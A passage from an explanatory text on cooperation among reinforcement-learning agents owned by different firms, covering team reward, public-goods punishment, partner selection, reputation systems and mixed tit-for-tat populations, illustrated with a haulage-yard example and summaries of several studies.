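Disagreement between owners is a problem for team reward mainly before deployment. If the owners can't agree on how to weight their rewards, they have no team reward to train on. If they do agree, all the agents learn the same target and have no reason to punish each other over what is fair. An owner who accepted bad weights or believed a rival's false report has no defence afterwards, because its agent will keep working toward the agreed total.

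Conditional cooperators have to settle the disagreement during play, where punishment can make it worse. The score of 0.12 in the asymmetric Coins game is the clearest evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the damage punishment caused, because the experiment had no agents that followed different welfare functions without punishing. Agents can also fail without punishment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two models trained to make way for emergency vehicles, one by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

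Firms that never negotiate can use conditional cooperation but not shared reward, even though conditional cooperation is the riskier approach when their ideas of fairness differ. Its main advantage is that an agent can refuse a bad division, but in the crane game the first firm loses at least 2 points per round by refusing, and the second loses at least 1. The firms would do better to agree on a session, or on a coin toss, before either agent starts booking.

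## Groups of more than two agents

When an agent with one partner detects a defection, it knows who is responsible, and if it stops cooperating, it hurts only that partner. In a larger group, any member could have caused a bad result, and an agent that stops cooperating also harms the members who did nothing wrong.

### A public good for five firms

Suppose five haulage firms share a yard, and each week every firm decides whether to send a crew to clear it. A firm that sends a crew loses 5 points, and each crew gives all five firms 3 points apiece, including the sender. This is a public-goods game, in which firms that contribute nothing still benefit from others' contributions.

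| Crews sent | Firm that sent a crew | Firm that sent none | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A firm earns 2 more by keeping its crew at home, whatever the others do. If every firm does this, each earns 0 instead of 10.

If one firm stops sending its crew, the other four earn 7 each. A CCC agent sees only its own earnings, so it can tell that a crew is missing, but the other four firms look equally likely to be responsible.

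Seeing who defected helps only partly. If one firm retaliates by withdrawing its own crew, the defector's payoff falls from 12 to 9, and the payoff of each of the three firms still sending crews falls from 7 to 4. The innocent firms therefore lose 9 points in total, while the defector loses 3. The retaliating firm earns 2 more that week, so the others may mistake it for a second defector.

One retaliating firm is also a weak deterrent. If one firm withdraws its crew for good, a defector that keeps defecting earns 9 a week, only 1 less than it would by cooperating. The defector gains 2 in the first week, so the threat works only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. If all four others withdraw for good, δ needs to be at least only 1/6, but the whole group earns nothing.

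Mistakes also do more damage in groups. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) points out that after one player's mistake, the others see each other defecting, even if the first player tries to make amends. Suppose each of five firms sends a crew only if all the others did the week before, and one firm forgets. The next week, that firm sends its crew and the other four do not. From the third week on, no firm sends a crew, because each has just seen others fail to send one. After a similar mistake, two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects.

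A more forgiving rule would be to send a crew if at least three of the other four did. Cooperation then survives a single mistake, but one firm can defect permanently and earn 12 a week. Strict reciprocity prevents this. Sadhukhan, Shukla and Chakraborty (2021), in *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies*, find that strict reciprocators can keep constant defectors out if the players interact for long enough, and study how generous such a population can be while still keeping them out.

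The firms could instead fine the defector, which spares the innocent firms, but one of them has to pay to impose the fine. Suppose a fine costs the punisher 1, takes 3 from the defector and brings its crew back the following week. The returning crew is worth 3 to each of the other firms, or 2.7 at δ = 0.9, so any of them would pay if no other firm could. With four possible punishers, each does best if another firm pays. In the equilibrium where all four pay with the same probability, each pays 28% of the time, and the defection goes unpunished 27% of the time. With nine possible punishers, it goes unpunished 33% of the time.

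### Team reward as the group grows

Team reward is defined the same way for any number of agents. In the yard, a crew costs 5 and produces 15, so sending one always raises the total by 10. The firm that sends it loses 2 and the other four gain 12 between them. Any weight above 1/6 on the others' payoffs therefore makes cooperation the better choice, and full sharing gives them a weight of 1.

Each agent's effect on the total becomes harder to detect as the group grows. Suppose every firm sends a crew half the time and each crew adds 10 to the total. With four other firms, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the effect of one crew. With 99 other firms, the standard deviation would be about 50, and a firm would need about 25 times as many weeks to measure its own crew's effect equally well. Value decomposition can reduce this problem, and it suits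 the yard particularly well because the total is exactly a sum of separate contributions.

Even a perfectly trained team-reward group can be exploited. One selfish firm among four team-reward firms earns 12 a week, while the other four earn 7 each.

### One selfish learner and four imitators

Eccles and colleagues also tested their imitators in five-player games, training four of them alongside one innovator, the selfish learner. One type of imitator judged niceness with the learned network described earlier, and the other used a score that the researchers wrote by hand for each game.

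In Clean Up, the hand-written score counted how much waste a player removed. Each game began with the river slightly too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody could eat until somebody cleaned it. Groups with either type of imitator cleaned far more and earned far more in total than five selfish learners. The learned network did nearly as well as the hand-written score. In a typical game, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it, so the work was divided fairly evenly.

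Harvest has the opposite problem, because players have to hold back. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The hand-written score therefore gave more credit for picking an apple with others close by. Five selfish learners did well early in training, then worse as they learned to pick faster. Eccles and colleagues measured how far into the game the average apple was picked. Steady picking would give 0.5, but the selfish group scored 0.1.

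Groups with imitators also began to strip the orchard early in training, but later recovered. Those with the hand-written score recovered sooner and earned more. The researchers suggest that scarcity may help the learned network, because each apple taken then affects the other players more.

To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, the researchers trained a separate network to predict every player's actions in Clean Up and measured how strongly each player influenced the others. When imitators used the hand-written score, the innovator's influence on them was 0.97, compared with 0.28 between imitators and 0.27 between selfish learners. When they used the learned network instead, the innovator's influence was 0.35, compared with 0.22 between imitators.

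Copying the innovator's habits did not increase cooperation by itself, so the imitators also needed their reward for matching its niceness. When several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean continued learning together without imitators, cleaning and total reward soon fell. The innovator had been cooperating because the imitators made cooperation worthwhile.

The yard example shows why four imitators have such a strong effect. If they all copy one firm's decision from the week before, that firm saves 2 points by keeping its crew at home and loses 12 the following week. But the imitators already know whose behaviour to match, so they don't have to identify the defector. The researchers did not test imitators with two selfish learners, where one could free-ride on the other's good behaviour. Only the innovator trains on its individual reward.

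### Helping around a circle

Tit-for-tat assumes that the agent receiving help can return it. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied cases where it can't. In their game Collect, each of four players has its own room. Picking up another player's coin lowers the collector's reward by 1 and raises the owner's by 2. In the circular version, the first player's room contains only the second player's coins, the second's contains only the third's, and so on back to the first. Everyone gains if all four collect, but no player can repay the one that helped it.

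Their agent uses graph-based tit-for-tat. Before the game, it trains a separate policy for each combination of players it might help, on those players' summed rewards. During the game, it keeps a map of who is helping whom. It compares what each player has received with what that player has given to anyone, then looks for loops through which its own help can come back to it. If a player in the loop defects, the agent can look for a shorter loop without that player.

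The table gives per-step results for the circular game, multiplied by 100. Safety and the partner's gain from cooperating are defined as in the two-player tournaments, except that three agents use the strategy or defect.

| Strategy | Total reward | Partner's gain from cooperating | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
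| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Ordinary tit-for-tat earned 64.1 when the same players could help each other in pairs, so the circle was what defeated it.

The main difficulty is drawing the map. In a further test, Safety was 0.3 when the researchers gave the agents the true map, but fell to −14.1 when the agents had to work out for themselves who was cooperating. That was almost as bad as unconditional cooperation, and partners again gained by defecting. The number of policies to train also doubles with each additional player. As with amTFT, the agents share rewards only in training, and each owner keeps its own payoff in the real game.

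### Leaving defectors

When agents interact in pairs, the victim of a defection knows who defected and can find another partner. The defector then loses a partner, but the rest of the group is not harmed. The victim also has its own reason to leave, so no agent has to volunteer to punish defectors.

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) tested whether learning agents cooperate more when they can leave a partner. Twenty Q-learners, each trained only on its own payoff, played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could leave, and both then received new partners at random, knowing nothing about their past. With random matching and no choice of partner, the agents quickly learned to defect. When they could leave, about 75% of outcomes were mutual cooperation after five million episodes.

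Most agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner but stay with it anyway. From the second round, they mostly cooperated, either always or by tit-for-tat, and many left partners that defected. Because of the opening defection, an agent that switches partners gets less reward at first than it would by staying with a cooperating one.

A single opening defection only weakly deters exploitation, though. Over a 20-round episode, two agents that defect once and then cooperate earn 58 each. An agent that defected again in the second round while its partner cooperated, then left and did the same to new partners, would earn 60. In practice, it would struggle to find such partners, because cooperators stay together and the agents looking for partners are increasingly other defectors. If agents defected for two rounds before cooperating, the exploiter's average would fall from 3 to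 2.33 per round. When the researchers let agents learn separate behaviour for a third stage, the agents learned to defect for two rounds, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60%. The researchers attribute this to the larger set of strategies and frequent switching, which made good long-term behaviour harder to identify.

The same three researchers also studied the mathematics. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, gave policy-gradient learners a fixed rule to stay only after mutual cooperation. For episodes of two rounds, they proved that cooperation starts to grow if:

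b × (variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities) > 2c

The haulage payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to b = 3 and c = 1. If every agent cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and leaving achieves nothing, because the next partner will be no better. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so the condition requires b to be more than eight times c (the paper gives the looser bound of four times). The haulage payoffs therefore fail it for two-round episodes, although longer episodes make cooperation easier. When agents stayed or left regardless of what their partner did, they always ended up defecting.

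When agents can't choose their partners, a larger pool weakens retaliation. Suppose an agent at δ = 0.9 meets one of *k* others at random each round, and each of them remembers how the agent behaved at their last meeting. The next meeting with the same partner has an average weight of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1*k*) relative to the current round. In the haulage game, tit-for-tat deters defection only if this weight is at least 1/3, so it stops working when *k* is above 18.

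Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found a similar effect among 32 deep Q-learners on networks. In randomly wired networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once agents had more than about six neighbours on average. However, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, found that cooperation peaked at an intermediate neighbourhood size.

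Son and colleagues also let agents choose partners, which made mutual cooperation common. Showing agents their partner's identity helped only if they also saw enough of its past behavior. When they saw the identity and only the latest move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, but it recovered to over 50% when they saw the last five or ten moves. A cooperator attracts many partners and, when it can identify them, has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector, while a defector needs to learn to exploit only one victim.

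### Reputation

Reputation lets an agent respond to a defection against another agent. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps another gains a good reputation, and a third agent helps it because of that reputation. Strangers can then cooperate without expecting to meet again.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn how to rate each other. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. Every agent learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours from 0 to 1. Their method, LR2, then rescales each agent's training signal by its reputation:

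training signal = β × own payoff + (1 − β) × reputation × own payoff

With β = 0.5, a defector that earns 4 and has a reputation of 0.1 trains on a reward of 2.2, while a cooperator that earns 3 and has a reputation of 0.9 trains on a reward of 2.85. The agents learned to give defectors ratings below 0.1.

In a mild prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gained 0.1 over mutual cooperation, all LR2 agents cooperated, as did 95% of agents that could see reputations but trained on their own payoffs. When the gain was 0.3, LR2 agents still cooperated 98% of the time, but cooperation disappeared without the reward rescaling. Cooperation at the higher gain therefore depends on giving up individual reward. An owner would have to accept a training signal that understates its agent's gains from defection, and a rival could train its agent without the rescaling.

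*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's own reward unchanged. It identifies a different attribution problem, in which an agent has to work out how its actions will eventually affect its rewards through other agents' opinions. In the paper's game, a donor gives up some reward to help a recipient, which then rates the donor. Future donors see the rating, act on it and are rated in turn, so the effects of one donation spread along many paths.

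The learner first fits models of how the others donate and rate, using only public observations. It then simulates the interactions and calculates how a small change in its behaviour would alter every later rating and donation, and so its total reward. In the main test, it played with one partner that became more generous as both players' reputations rose and one that never gave anything. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Learners that relied on sampled rewards, including LR2, ended up giving almost nothing.

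When each pair met only once, the result fell to 79%, and the learner gave every donor the same rating. In groups of up to 30, the result was 93% to 95% against partners that approve of helping those in good standing and refusing everyone else. These tests placed one learner in a population that followed fixed rules, so they show that an owner's agent can adapt to an established reputation system, but not that a group of such learners would create one. In a prisoner's dilemma version, the learner also exploited partners in good standing, which served its owner but not the group.

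### Tit-for-tat players among Q-learners

In a large group, some agents may reciprocate while others pursue their own reward. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, simulated this with 10,000 players on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Some were Q-learners, which trained on their own payoffs and could see how many neighbours had cooperated. The others played tit-for-tat, each copying the last move of one neighbour chosen at random, so they often punished neighbours that had cooperated.

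With only Q-learners, 29% of players cooperated. With only tit-for-tat players, cooperation stayed near its starting value of 50%, because they had nothing to copy but each other. In an even mixture, 86% cooperated, and cooperation was almost complete when tit-for-tat players made up more than 80% of the group but not all of it. Q-learners next to tit-for-tat players learned that these neighbours soon defected in return. With two or more such neighbours, they preferred to cooperate whatever the others had just done. Tit-for-tat players then copied their cooperation and spread it further. Neighbouring Q-learners continued to cooperate less with each other.

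This worked even though the retaliation was poorly aimed, partly because agents had little to gain by defecting. An agent earned 1.1 by defecting against a cooperator, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Cooperation declined as the researchers raised the payoff for defecting.

In a follow-up study, *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) replaced the tit-for-tat players with ones that cooperate only if at least a set number of their four neighbours did. Overall cooperation rose when that number was two or fewer and fell when it was four. When it was zero or one, the Q-learners themselves cooperated less than they would have without these players, because the players were easy to exploit.

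Players with a threshold of three gave the Q-learners a stronger reason to cooperate, but only while these strict players were a minority. Cooperation peaked when strict players made up about 30% of the population. Beyond that, they increasingly had other strict players as neighbours, and each waited for the others to cooperate first. When a lone defector's payoff exceeded the payoff for mutual cooperation by more than about 0.18, the whole population defected, whatever the share of strict players.
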